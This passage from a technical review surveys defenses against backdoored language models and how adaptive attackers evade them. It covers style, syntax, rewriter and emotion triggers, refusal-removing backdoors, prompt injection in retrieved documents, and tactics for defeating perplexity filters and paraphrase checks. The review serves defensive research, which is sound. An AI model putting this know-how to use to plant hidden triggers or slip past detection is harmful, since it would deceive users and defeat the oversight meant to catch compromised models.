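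Human annotators in *Mind the Style of Text!* also found changed labels, judging that only 49.5% of 200 restyled sentences had kept their sentiment. This sample overstates how often restyling changes sentiment, because Qi and colleagues chose the sentences from those that fooled a clean classifier, and a sentence whose sentiment has changed is more likely to fool it.

The size of the correction is uncertain. Cui and colleagues found an ASR of 29% for the style trigger after perfect data cleaning, far below the 80% that Shen and colleagues measured on clean models. Subtracting the 29% from the ASR on the poisoned model leaves about 48 points attributable to the backdoor, three times the estimate of Shen and colleagues. The two teams' restyled texts may have differed in quality.

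With either baseline, ONION barely reduced the part of the attack it could have stopped. But by Shen and colleagues' figures, even a perfect defense would have lowered the biblical style's ASR on SST-2 by only about 15 points, unless it also repaired the damaged sentences. A small reduction in raw ASR is therefore weak evidence against a defense when the trigger is a style. The same caution applies to the combined trigger, because Hou and colleagues don't report how often a clean model gives the attacker's label to their subjunctive sentences. One of their rewrites changes a claim that the plot "offers few surprises" to one that it "might offer several surprises" if the film were better, which could mislead any classifier.

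The objection is weaker for newer attacks. You and Lowd told a language model to rewrite each SST-2 test sentence in the chosen style and make its sentiment negative. Seven annotators checked small samples of the poisoned texts. The sentiment matched the label in 93% to 100% of texts rewritten with a single style attribute, 93% of unaltered reviews and 18% of texts with the syntactic trigger. When the language model paraphrased without any particular style, the ASR was only 10.9%, so rewriting alone caused few errors.

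Wei and colleagues avoid labels. Their backdoored models answer the request normally and add a sentence promoting the attacker's website, which a clean model would not be expected to write. Support tickets in biblical style triggered that sentence at least 97% of the time on all four models tested, while ordinary tickets triggered it at most 2.5% of the time.

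## Can comparing a model's answers before and after a paraphrase expose a trigger?

Back-translation lowers accuracy because the model answers the reworded text. A defender can avoid this by running the model twice, on the original text and on a paraphrase. If the answers agree, the user gets the answer to the original. If they differ, the defender treats the text as suspect and can reject it.

If a model's answer changes when its input is paraphrased, the original text may have contained a trigger, because a paraphrase should keep the text's meaning but can remove the trigger. The check misses an attack if the trigger survives the paraphrase, because the model then gives the attacker's answer both times. It raises a false alarm if the model's answer to a harmless text changes.

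How well this comparison works therefore depends on the paraphraser. With the Chinese back-translation from *Hidden Killer*, comparing BERT's answers would have caught at most about 9% of the successful syntactic attacks and wrongly flagged at least 7% of harmless reviews because their labels changed.

### Watching the output of a text generator

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) tested output comparison on models that write text. They backdoored English-to-German translation models to output one fixed malicious phrase instead of the translation, and a dialog model trained on film subtitles to give offensive replies. They used one poisoned training example for every two clean ones.

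Two labels either match or don't, but two pieces of text need a measure of distance. Sun and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts through BERT's internal representations of them. Their first check deletes each word of the input x in turn and takes the largest change in the output f:

score(x) = maxᵢ distance( f(x), f(x without word i) )

The first check removes words one at a time, as ONION does, but measures the change in the suspect model's output instead of the input's perplexity. The model must translate the original sentence and each shortened version, which takes 27 translations for a 26-word sentence. The second check compares the model's outputs for the original and a paraphrase, which takes only two runs.

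Both checks assume that similar inputs should produce similar outputs. This assumption holds for translation but often fails in conversation. Sun and colleagues' dialog model answered "what 's your name?" with "David" and "what is your name?" with "John", so a harmless change of wording looked like a trigger.

Their solution was to run the comparison backwards. A second model, trained on clean data with inputs and outputs swapped, estimates p(x | y), the probability of the input x given the output y. With x′ as the altered input and y′ as its output, the score is

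score(x) = |log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)| / (number of words in x)

The answers "David" and "John" make a question about someone's name about equally probable, so the score stays low if the answer changes from one to the other. A malicious answer unrelated to the input makes the input improbable, so the score rises when the altered input gets a normal answer.

The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs each method caught, followed by the percentage of clean inputs it wrongly flagged. The translation results are for WMT-14, the larger of the two translation datasets.

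| Task and trigger | ONION | Word deletion | Paraphrase | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, inserted word | 97 / 7 | 98 / 4 | 98 / 3 | 98 / 2 |
| Translation, syntax | 58 / 40 | 57 / 38 | 95 / 5 | 95 / 3 |
| Translation, synonyms | 67 / 37 | 65 / 28 | 82 / 19 | 93 / 4 |
| Dialog, inserted word | 94 / 3 | 96 / 21 | 93 / 18 | 97 / 2 |
| Dialog, syntax | 58 / 35 | 61 / 34 | 83 / 15 | 3 / 4 |
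| Dialog, synonyms | 61 / 41 | 68 / 34 | 80 / 25 | 93 / 5 |

The 3% for backward probability is almost certainly a misprint for 93%. In that test, the overlap between the model's replies and the offensive text was 0.44, the same as in the synonym test below it, where the method caught 93%.

Every method detected inserted trigger words. In dialog, however, both output comparisons wrongly flagged about a fifth of clean inputs. ONION wrongly flagged 3%, because it doesn't use the output and so isn't affected when one answer says "David" and the other says "John". Deletion did little better than guessing against syntactic and synonym triggers, whichever measurement it was paired with.

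Sun and colleagues also tried an attack with no trigger in the input. It uses correctly labeled training examples that are close in meaning to the sentence the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Backward probability caught 86% to 90% of these cases while flagging 12% to 17% of clean inputs. ONION did no better than chance.

The syntax result contradicts *Hidden Killer*, where the trigger survived nearly every back-translation. Here the paraphrase check caught 95% of the syntactic triggers, and even back-translation through German, with no comparison of outputs, almost stopped the attack. The BLEU score between the model's output and the attacker's phrase, which measures their overlap from 0 to 100, fell from 99.8 to 4.4. The training data may explain the difference. Ordinary translation examples, unlike SST-2, must include many sentences that open with a subordinate clause, so the model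 couldn't treat clause order alone as the trigger. It may have relied partly on SCPN's awkward wording, which back-translation would smooth out.

Results were mixed for synonyms, which ought to be easier to reword. German back-translation reduced the overlap to 4.8 on WMT-14 but only to 25.0 on the smaller IWSLT-14 dataset. On IWSLT-14, the paraphrase check caught 71% of the attacks and flagged 24% of the clean inputs.

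Backward probability is the best method in the table, but it was tested under favorable conditions. Sun and colleagues describe their defenses as needing no auxiliary model, yet this one needs a second model and enough clean paired text to train it. The malicious translation was also a short phrase unrelated to the input. If a backdoor translated a contract faithfully except for one changed number, most of the input would still be probable given the output, so the score would barely change. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* applies the same idea to AI agents by having the model reconstruct the user's instruction from its own reasoning and checking that the two match.

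### Why a plain request to paraphrase isn't enough

*ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returned to classifiers, whose answers are simple to compare, and focused on the paraphrase. When simply asked to paraphrase, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT replaced a few words with synonyms and left the rest alone. It kept a subordinate clause at the start of a sentence, preserved a biblical style, and left the trigger word "likelihood" in place.

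More detailed instructions helped only a little. Yan and colleagues wrote three longer prompts that explicitly allowed ChatGPT to change the sentence structure or asked it to simplify. The best one, which asked for clarity and simplicity, exposed 57.5% of the style-trigger attacks and 29.5% of the syntactic-trigger attacks. The other two exposed fewer than half of the style attacks and under a fifth of the syntactic ones.

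Yan and colleagues search for the paraphrasing prompt automatically. Their method, ParaFuzz, borrows from fuzzing, a software-testing technique that randomly varies an input and keeps the variations that reach code no earlier input reached. Every ParaFuzz prompt begins "Paraphrase these sentences and make them", and the search varies the ending, starting from phrases such as "sound like a young girl".

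### Searching without knowing the trigger

To score a prompt, the defender needs texts that set off the backdoor, but doesn't know the trigger. ParaFuzz therefore uses PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion tool, to search for words that push the suspect model toward the target label when added to clean text. Yan and colleagues inserted these words into clean examples from the victim class, the class the attacker wants mislabeled, and kept the examples that fooled the model.

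The recovered words seldom match the real trigger. For a model whose trigger was "tale", PICCOLO's list included "arabian", "nursery", "farmhouse" and "malvern". The list is therefore useless as a blocklist, but its words do set off the backdoor, which is all the search requires.

The defender now has a set of clean texts and a set of mock attacks. Write F for the suspect model and G(p, x) for ChatGPT's paraphrase of x under prompt p. ParaFuzz flags x when

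F(x) ≠ F(G(p, x))

A flagged mock attack counts as a true positive and a flagged clean text as a false positive. The prompt's detection score is its F1, which combines precision and recall. A prompt that changes the model's answer on 45 of 50 mock attacks and 5 of 50 clean texts has a precision, recall and F1 of 90%.

ParaFuzz also records which mock attacks each prompt exposes, a measure that Yan and colleagues call sentence coverage. Suppose one prompt exposes the first and second of three attacks and another exposes the second and third. Their recall is the same, but the second prompt exposes an attack that the first misses, so a variation on it may be worth trying. Without this record, the search could keep refining prompts that all fail on the same hard cases. One such case begins with the trigger phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience" and then praises some notebooks. ChatGPT treated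 the trigger as part of the message and paraphrased the text as "Nice little book, mostly for fixing your conscience."

In each round, ParaFuzz takes the highest-scoring prompt and has ChatGPT write ten variations of each of three kinds. The first kind keeps the important words or replaces them with synonyms or opposites. The second keeps the form of the phrase, such as "narrate like a storyteller". The third deletes, adds and swaps words at random and splices prompts together. A variation joins the pool if it beats the best score so far or exposes an attack that no earlier prompt exposed. The search ends when a prompt reaches a preset score (95% in one experiment) or after 300 variations, about ten rounds.

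The prompt "Gossiping like a school girl" worked against the biblical-style trigger because gossip calls for short sentences and modern words. With this prompt, a review that said Orange County "hath created in it an unusually vivid set of characters" was paraphrased as "Orange County has all these crazy characters", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which was correct. Some other winning prompts, such as "Screaming like a friendly bear" and "Jumbled as a crossword puzzle", are harder to explain.

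### Results on 27 backdoored models

Yan and colleagues tested ParaFuzz on 24 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The triggers in these models were single characters, words or phrases. They also tested three models that covered embedding poisoning, which changes only the model's internal representation of one trigger word, and attacks using the style and syntactic triggers.

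| Test | ONION, F1 | ParaFuzz, F1 | ParaFuzz, attacks caught | ParaFuzz, clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 TrojAI models, average | 83.6% | 90.6% | 87.6% | about 5% |
| Embedding poisoning, IMDB | 94.2% | 93.4% | 90.3% | about 3% |
| Style, SST-2 | 57.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | about 8% |
| Syntax, AG News | 10.2% | 77.6% | 66.0% | about 4% |
| All 27 models, average | 80.3% | 90.1% | | |

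The last column follows from the published precision and recall, given 200 clean test texts per model. The recall figures appear to count only triggered texts that fooled the model. For one TrojAI model, the attack worked on 188 of 200 texts (94%), and the published recall of 87.8% matches 165 out of 188.

The overall average combines a modest lead for ParaFuzz over ONION on inserted triggers with large gains on style and syntax triggers. Inserted triggers, the kind ONION was built for, made up 25 of the 27 tests. On the TrojAI models the two were about equally precise, but ParaFuzz caught 88% of the attacks and ONION 76%. ONION did better on one TrojAI model and slightly better on embedding poisoning. The style and syntax gains come from one model each.

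The syntax result is still the more impressive one, because the best handwritten prompt caught only 29.5% of those attacks and the prompt found by the search caught more than twice as many, though a third got through. It is also unclear why a search scored on mock triggers made of words would find a prompt that undoes a trigger based on clause order.

ParaFuzz's result on style triggers may overstate how well it detects backdoors. If Yan and colleagues' restyled sentences misled clean classifiers as often as Shen and colleagues' did, many of the attacks ParaFuzz caught were ordinary classifier mistakes that a plain rewording corrected. Catching those mistakes is useful to someone relying on the label, but it wouldn't show that ParaFuzz had detected a backdoor, and ParaFuzz might flag the same sentences on a model without one.

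It is also unclear how the winning prompts were found. In one appendix, Yan and colleagues score prompts on the real triggers to separate the effect of fuzzing from the quality of PICCOLO's substitutes. This search improved F1 by more than five points on 16 of the 24 TrojAI models, and the appendix lists the best prompt for each model. The next appendix gives the same list as the source of ParaFuzz's prompts, alongside scores identical to the main results. The main text, however, describes scoring prompts on substitutes and names a different starting prompt. This may be a cross-referencing error, but if the main TrojAI results did use the real triggers, they overstate what a defender could achieve.

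ParaFuzz's performance also depends on the paraphraser. When Yan and colleagues repeated the test on nine TrojAI models with Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, ParaFuzz's average F1 fell from 92.9% to 86.8%. The best of the older defenses averaged 84.1%, and ParaFuzz beat the older defenses on six of the nine models.

### What the defender has to supply

The TrojAI tests used only 20 clean examples from the victim class. But in real use the defender doesn't know which class that is, and so has to try each possible pair of victim and target classes. There are two such pairs for a two-label classifier and twelve for AG News, which has four topics.

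Trigger inversion is the more demanding requirement. Yan and colleagues describe a defender who can query the suspect model, but tools like PICCOLO generally use gradient-based optimization, which requires the model's weights. They also need a fixed target output. *Probe before You Talk* points out that a backdoor making a chat model obey any harmful request has no single target, because the output depends on the request. The same paper found the two output comparisons of Sun and colleagues unreliable on chat models.

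The search took 144 minutes per model on average. It happens once, but testing 300 prompts on 100 texts requires 30,000 paraphrases. After that, each incoming text needs one paraphrase, which took about three seconds, and two runs of the classifier.

False alarms are the larger ongoing problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming texts carry the syntactic trigger. At the measured rates, ParaFuzz would catch 66 of them and flag about 396 of the 9,900 harmless texts, or six harmless texts for every attack caught. For the style trigger, the ratio would be nine to one. The test sets contain as many attacks as clean texts, which makes precision look far better than it would be in most real traffic. A service could tolerate these false alarms more easily if it sent flagged texts to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them.

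The prompts also suit only some tasks. A film review rewritten in the voice of a gossiping schoolgirl is still recognizably positive or negative. But the same rewriting would change the meaning of a legal question or a request for code, so the model's answer could change for reasons unrelated to a trigger.

### A trigger that the paraphraser adds

ParaFuzz fails on both poisoned and clean texts if the trigger is ChatGPT's own writing style. A poisoned text keeps the trigger when ChatGPT paraphrases it, so the model's two answers agree and the attack passes. A clean text gains the trigger, so its answer changes and ParaFuzz flags it.

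Yan and colleagues considered this case and argued that the defender could detect it, because paraphrasing would keep moving clean validation texts from the victim class to the target label. The defender could then switch to another language model. They also argued that machine-written text would be hard to use as a trigger because it is hard to identify.

The argument about validation texts is sound, but the one about difficulty is not. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used text rewritten by ChatGPT as the trigger and reached an average attack success rate of 97.35% on BERT across five datasets, with 90.24% on the short sentences of SST-2 and above 99% on long reviews. The paper didn't test this attack against ParaFuzz. Yan and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker, and nobody else appears to have published such a test, so it isn't known whether a different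 paraphraser would write differently enough from ChatGPT to remove the trigger.

### Comparing answers word by word

The wording of the instruction still matters with newer paraphrasers. In tests on hardware-design code, Yang and colleagues also told GPT-5 to assume the request was unsafe and paraphrase it into a safe one. The average attack success rate was then 23.9% on VerilogEval and 13.3% on ResBench, compared with 68.6% and 48.3% for back-translation. This supports the premise of ParaFuzz, although Yang and colleagues used a single fixed instruction and didn't compare the model's answers before and after paraphrasing.

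Meaningful triggers could survive paraphrasing. When the trigger word was "security", attacks still succeeded 49% of the time on VerilogEval after paraphrasing with the instruction to make the request safe. Comparing answers before and after that paraphrase would have missed about half of these attacks.

Yang and colleagues' own defense, Semantic Consensus Decoding, makes the comparison inside the model while it writes. A small language model first reduces the request to what the circuit must do. For example, it cuts "Provide a security 8-bit synchronous counter, the code should be clean" to "8-bit synchronous counter". The suspect model then scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) twice, once given the full request and once given the reduced one. The defense combines the two sets of scores as

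ℓ = ℓ_reduced + e^(−βD) × (ℓ_full − ℓ_reduced)

where D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets, taken over the whole vocabulary, and β is 1.5. When the two nearly agree, the weight is close to 1 and the full request decides. At D = 2 the weight is 0.05, and the model in effect answers the reduced request. There is no threshold and no rejection, so a harmless adjective costs the user little.

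Across three code models and three triggers, this defense cut the average attack success rate from about 89% to 2.16% on VerilogEval and 1.39% on ResBench. Designs passed their tests about as often as those from models without a backdoor, or more often.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that the defense limits how far any trigger can shift the scores. If a trigger shifts the scores by Δ, and D is about equal to Δ, the shift that remains is Δe^(−βΔ), which never exceeds 1/(βe), or about 0.25. The assumption about D can fail because D is an average over the vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of a single token by 10 in a vocabulary of 32,000, D would be only 0.056, and about 9.2 of the 10 points would remain. The low success rates suggest that the backdoors they trained shifted many scores at once, but the proof doesn't guarantee that others would.

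The method also needs the model's next-token scores, which a paid interface may not provide, and it relies on the trigger being in a part of the request that the circuit doesn't depend on. That part is fairly easy to identify in a hardware specification, but a film review has no such part, since almost any word in it can help show whether the reviewer liked the film.

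## What happens when the attacker knows the defense?

ONION worked best against attackers who did not account for it. An adaptive attacker knows which defense is in use and can choose a trigger that breaks its assumptions. These defenses assume that there is one outlier to remove, that malicious text has high perplexity, or that rewriting adds nothing of its own. Resetting the threshold helps only up to a point, because the scores of clean and triggered texts can overlap.

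### The most a threshold can achieve

Suppose a detector gives each text a score, such as its perplexity, and flags every text above a threshold. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered texts it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean texts it flags. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the scores of clean and triggered texts are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of scores, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The scores above the threshold form one such set, so

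TPR ≤ FPR + TV

*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated content, takes this inequality from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) notes that catching 90% of AI-written text with 1% false alarms would require a TV of at least 0.89. The limit holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to triggers.

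The made-up numbers below show how it works for a perplexity filter.

| Perplexity | Clean texts | Triggered texts, careless attacker | Triggered texts, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| 100 to 300 | 35% | 30% | 36% |
| Over 300 | 15% | 60% | 17% |

With scores sorted into bands, the total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the clean column and the attacker's column. It is 0.45 for the careless attacker and 0.03 for the adaptive one. A filter that flags every text scoring over 300 catches 60% of the careless attacker's texts but only 17% of the adaptive attacker's, and it flags 15% of clean texts in both cases. If 100 of 10,000 texts carry the adaptive trigger, the filter catches 17 of them and flags 1,485 harmless ones. Against the adaptive attacker, no threshold can raise the TPR more than three percentage points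 above the FPR. If an attacker matched the clean distribution exactly, the filter would do no better than flagging texts at random.

A defender who sees many texts from one sender can do better. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses a bound which implies that the total variation distance between collections of n independent texts from the two distributions is at least 1 − 2e^(−n·TV²/2), where TV is the distance for a single text. But at a TV of 0.03, the bound reaches 0.9 only after about 6,700 texts, and a backdoor attacker may need to send just one.

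The limit applies to the score, though, and a different score may separate the texts better. A working trigger can't make triggered texts identical to clean ones, because the backdoored model has to distinguish them. The model acts as a detector whose TPR is the attack success rate (ASR) and whose FPR is the rate at which clean texts produce the attacker's output. The biblical-style trigger of Wei and colleagues had an ASR of at least 97% and an FPR of at most 2.5%, so the TV between triggered and clean texts was at least 0.945, a difference that perplexity didn't capture.

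### More than one outlier

In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested whether ONION could handle more than one trigger word. They planted a backdoor in a general pre-trained BERT, and it carried over to classifiers that others built from that model. The backdoor makes the classifier's answers wrong without aiming for a particular label. On SST-2 reviews containing the trigger, a clean classifier scored 92.20% and the backdoored one 51.26%, about the same as guessing.

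ONION was tested on three tasks: classifying film reviews, spotting duplicate questions, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. With one trigger word in each input, ONION brought accuracy back to its level on ordinary data. With two, it failed to clean most of the triggered inputs. The tests used a threshold of 10, described as the strictest setting, but a threshold of 0 deletes more words, so the results may understate what ONION could do.

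Independent misses probably don't explain the whole failure. If the defense missed each trigger word independently, at the rate in Chen and colleagues' tests for *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, only about a third of inputs with two trigger words would get through, but most do. The two words may make each other harder to detect. After one meaningless string, GPT-2 may assign a higher probability to a second, and deleting either one leaves the other in the text.

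Extra trigger words raise the perplexity of the whole text. In Li and colleagues' *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, a single rare word raised the average perplexity of SST-2 reviews from 234.86 to 485.67. A second word should raise it further, so a filter on whole texts could catch some inputs that ONION misses by scoring words one at a time.

### Perplexity in the clean range

Whole-text filters fail if the attacker can lower the perplexity. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a language model will later retrieve. This isn't a backdoor, but the defender can use the same perplexity filter. They compared 100 malicious documents with 100 clean ones from a collection of financial texts:

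| Documents | Average GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|
| Clean | 46.6 |
| Malicious | 154.1 |
| Malicious, after one simple change | 14.4 |

The change didn't make the attack less effective, and Chang and colleagues concluded that perplexity filtering is inadequate as a main defense. This holds for a filter that flags only high values. But 14.4 is less than a third of the clean average, so a filter that also flagged unusually low perplexity might catch these documents, although it would probably also flag legal boilerplate and forms.

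Low perplexity is a less reliable signal in long texts. Reviews rewritten by ChatGPT had an average perplexity of 76.59 on SST-2, against 234.86 for the originals. On IMDB, where reviews are much longer, they averaged 23.92 against 30.22. In Li and colleagues' tests, the syntactic trigger's average was close to that of the originals only on SST-2, at 259.81. On the other four datasets it was about twice that of the originals, so a filter would have a larger difference to detect.

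### A rewriter with a style of its own

Back-translation and paraphrase can't remove a trigger if the rewriting itself acts as one. *Kallima* (2022) used back-translation through Chinese as the trigger. According to the paper, translation systems learn mostly from formal text such as news and Wikipedia, so their output is more formal than what people usually write. An automatic formality score averaged 0.84 for back-translated SST-2 reviews and 0.18 for the originals.

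The resulting backdoor had an ASR of 80.02% on SST-2, 93.24% on the OLID tweets and 71.58% on AG's News. *Kallima* suggests that the trigger was weaker on AG's News because news is already formal, so the classifier had less of a difference to learn. The poisoned examples also kept their correct labels, which makes them harder for a person checking the data to spot.

Li and colleagues found that other rewriters also leave a recognizable style. They used mislabeled examples. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) on BERT across five datasets.

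| Rewriter used as the trigger | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Google Translate, through Chinese | 94.9% |
| mBART, a translation model | 93.3% |
| BART, a summarization model | 96.9% |
| ChatGPT | 97.35% |

These triggers have drawbacks for the attacker. On SST-2, the classifier with the ChatGPT backdoor lost 5.43 points of clean accuracy, perhaps because it mistook some ordinary short reviews for rewritten ones. Further training on clean data cut that backdoor's ASR from 90.24% to 56.14%, while the rare-word backdoor stayed at 100%. On the three datasets of longer reviews, the ChatGPT backdoor's ASR was still between 88% and 97% after further training.

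Neither paper's main experiments include a rewriting defense, so its effect on these triggers has to be inferred. If the defender uses the same translator as the attacker, triggered texts should keep the trigger and harmless ones should gain it, as in the case Yan and colleagues considered for ParaFuzz. At the ASR that *Kallima* measured on SST-2, about 80% of negative reviews could be classified as positive, which is 40% of all reviews if half are negative. Yan and colleagues' check on clean validation texts would reveal this immediately.

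That check is less useful if the defender uses a different rewriter. A second translator might replace the first one's style or make the text even more formal. Li and colleagues tested each rewriter as a separate trigger, so their results don't show whether one rewriter's output activates a backdoor trained on another's.

### What stricter, random and combined defenses cost

The simplest response to an adaptive attacker is a stricter threshold. *MemPoison* (2026) tested this on a perplexity filter for the notes an AI agent saves to its memory. Lowering the highest permitted perplexity from 200 to 75 cut the success rate of a simple attack from 59% to zero, but the agent's accuracy fell from 88% to 72%.

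Defenders can also vary the rewriting so that the attacker can't prepare for one particular version, but this doesn't help if the attack works on most versions. Chang and colleagues reworded users' queries before the search, using five paraphrases of each. On most of their eleven datasets, the malicious document's retrieval rate fell by less than 10 percentage points. On MSMARCO, a web-search dataset, the document reached the top five results 69.8% of the time without the defense and 67.9% with it. When the attacker prepared for rewording in general, the rate rose to 79.1%, even though the test used different paraphrases from those used in preparation.

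Paraphrasing can also do more damage than it prevents. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) planted an emoji trigger in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which writes by filling in blanks rather than from left to right. Paraphrasing the prompts lowered the ASR only from 100% to 94.92%, while the model's pass rate on normal behavior fell from 82.81% to 66.41%. Randomly dropping parts of the prompt also gave too little protection for the damage it did.

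Randomness is more useful when it hides what the detector checks. *Probe before You Talk* introduces BEAT, which attaches each incoming text to a harmful request, the probe, and checks whether the model stops refusing it. BEAT's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered text as more suspicious than a random clean one, averaged above 99.6% in the main tests. One adaptive attack cut this to 42%, worse than guessing. The researchers responded by keeping the probe secret and changing it at random. The defender then needs a supply of requests that the model reliably refuses, and has to sample several answers for each incoming text.

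Keeping the defense secret can help against backdoors because the attacker has to choose the trigger when planting the backdoor, perhaps before the defender has chosen a defense. Secrecy helps less against insertion triggers. In *BadPre*, the attacker only had to add a second trigger word to the input to evade the defense, without changing the model.

Combining detectors forces the attacker to evade all of them at once. Chen and colleagues' defense, DAN, combines detectors from different layers inside the model. At each of BERT's twelve layers, it measures how far a text's internal representation lies from those of clean texts, then puts these distances on a common scale and uses the largest. Averaged over four attacks on SST-2, DAN missed 0.77% of triggered texts, compared with 69.55% for the last layer alone and 23.16% for the sixth layer alone. But DAN needs the model's weights, so a customer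 using a paid interface can't run it.

False alarms add up when separate detectors run side by side. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of clean texts could together flag as many as 10%. The defender has to make each one less sensitive to keep the total at 5%.

### Defenders who attacked their own methods

Four of the defense papers discussed here tested their own method against an adaptive attacker: Chen and colleagues' DAN paper, *Probe before You Talk*, *DUP* (2025) and *Patronus* (2025). None of these four defenses deletes words or rewrites text. The test of ONION with two trigger words came from an attack paper, and Yan and colleagues did not test ParaFuzz against an adaptive attacker.

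Chen and colleagues trained backdoored models whose internal representations of triggered texts stayed close to those of clean ones. The table shows the share of triggered SST-2 texts that each defense missed, before and after this change. Every defense was set to wrongly reject about 5% of clean texts.

| Trigger | DAN | RAP | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0% → 1.48% | 0.61% → 98.74% | 17.43% → 17.76% |
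| Fixed sentence | 0.27% → 10.16% | 43.60% → 98.75% | 100% → 100% |

The attack targeted DAN but weakened RAP far more, which relies on how the suspect model responds to a small change in the input. ONION's results hardly changed because it doesn't use that model. An attacker who controls training can therefore undermine a defense that relies on the model's behavior, but has to change the text to get past ONION. This is a reason to combine the two kinds of defense, though each of these adaptive tests targeted only one kind.

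An adaptive test is informative only if the attack is serious. Chen and colleagues gave concealment a large weight in training and trained long enough for the model to learn it. *Patronus* checked that its three adaptive attacks worked with no defense in place. All three had a low ASR with one method of planting the backdoor, and only one had a high ASR with another. The defense withstood that attack. Without the check, the two failed attacks could have been mistaken for successes of the defense.

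## Do these defenses protect large language models and agents?

Most tests so far have used classifiers that assign one of a few labels to a short text. A chat model may receive a prompt many pages long, and it can answer most questions correctly in many ways. A defender who compares its answers therefore has to use a similarity score such as BERTScore and choose a cutoff.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, counted an attack as successful when the BERTScore between the model's reply and the attacker's sentence exceeded 0.85. This works well for detecting a planted sentence, since their attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 98.70% and 99.80% at cutoffs from 0.80 to 0.90. But it is a poor measure of ordinary answers, because each reply has to resemble one particular reference answer. At the 0.85 cutoff, a Llama 2 model without a backdoor scored only 18.40%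 on general instructions, so a defense could spoil many good answers without lowering clean accuracy much.

A backdoor that removes refusals doesn't even have a fixed output to measure against.

Long prompts dilute a trigger's effect on perplexity, but they can also hinder the attacker. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) poisoned a model that reviews scientific papers so that a short phrase in the abstract would produce a "strong accept". Even at a 50% poisoning rate, the phrase worked only 56% of the time. They suspected that the length of the papers weakened the phrase's influence.

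### Emotion as a trigger

Liu and colleagues rewrote about 1% of the fine-tuning examples in an emotional tone, which served as the trigger. The examples they print are mostly angry demands with no particular word in common. They compared this trigger with the composite and Sleeper attacks. The composite attack inserts two ordinary adverbs in different parts of the prompt and activates only when both are present. The Sleeper attack puts a short phrase stating the current year at the start.

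They then applied ONION with GPT-2, setting its threshold to flag about 5% of clean texts. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on AG's News before and after applying ONION.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Composite | Sleeper | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 96.70% → 25.75% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Vicuna | 89.70% → 43.78% | 100% → 100% | 99.95% → 99.95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 98.40% → 49.63% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
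| Mistral | 56.30% → 29.83% | 100% → 100% | 98.25% → 98.25% |

The composite attack is a good target for ONION because deleting either adverb disables the attack, and an adverb inserted at random seldom fits its context. The words of the Sleeper phrase, like those of any fixed sentence, are predictable from one another, so no single word stands out.

The emotional trigger has more cues than ONION can remove. Liu and colleagues added capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji to 500 neutral instructions. All three together set off the backdoor 45.3% of the time on average, compared with 98.4% for a full emotional rewrite. When they stripped these features from the emotional rewrites, the backdoor was still set off 93.1% of the time. The wording alone carried enough emotion, and deleting one word from an angry sentence does not remove the anger.

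The 45.3% is also a weakness of the attack, because people who write excitedly would often set off the backdoor by accident, and someone would probably notice.

ONION was no better at detecting the emotional prompts than at cleaning them. The table shows the share of texts it flagged and its AUROC, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Clean texts flagged | Composite flagged | Emotion flagged | AUROC, composite | AUROC, emotion |
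|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 5.30% | 50.52% | 5.70% | 94.05% | 57.38% |
| TREC (types of question) | 5.80% | 52.40% | 5.80% | 92.02% | 49.47% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 4.40% | 9.67% | 3.50% | 56.11% | 65.00% |

The Alpaca row is hard to reconcile with the other results. ONION flagged fewer than a tenth of the composite prompts on Alpaca, yet it cut their ASR from 89.95% to 11.67%. If it deletes words only from the texts it flags, the ASR could have fallen by at most about ten points. Perhaps the deletion test used a lower threshold than the detection test, although the paper describes only one way of setting the threshold.

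Rewriting is more promising. As a control, Liu and colleagues rewrote 200 instructions from each of four emotional styles in neutral language, keeping the meaning. ASR was 93% to 99% for the emotional versions and 0% for the neutral versions in all four styles, with clean accuracy within two points of the original. This is the most direct evidence that rewording can remove a style trigger. But the rewriter was told to remove emotion, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have no special reason to ask for that. Yan and colleagues found that a plain request to paraphrase left biblical style in place.

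### Detecting lost refusals

*Probe before You Talk* tested three older methods on backdoors that remove refusals. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned on 150 examples, 50 of them poisoned, with a word, a phrase or a longer text as the trigger. They also used five Llama 2 models that other researchers had backdoored during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training.

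Each method scored every prompt. ONION's score was the largest drop in perplexity from deleting one word. The other two methods, "deletion" and "paraphrase", were the output comparisons of Sun and colleagues, with BERTScore as the measure and translation through German as the paraphrase. The table shows the share of triggered harmful requests each method caught on Llama 3.1 when it flagged 5% of the prompts without a trigger. The requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts.

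| Trigger | ONION | Deletion | Paraphrase | BEAT |
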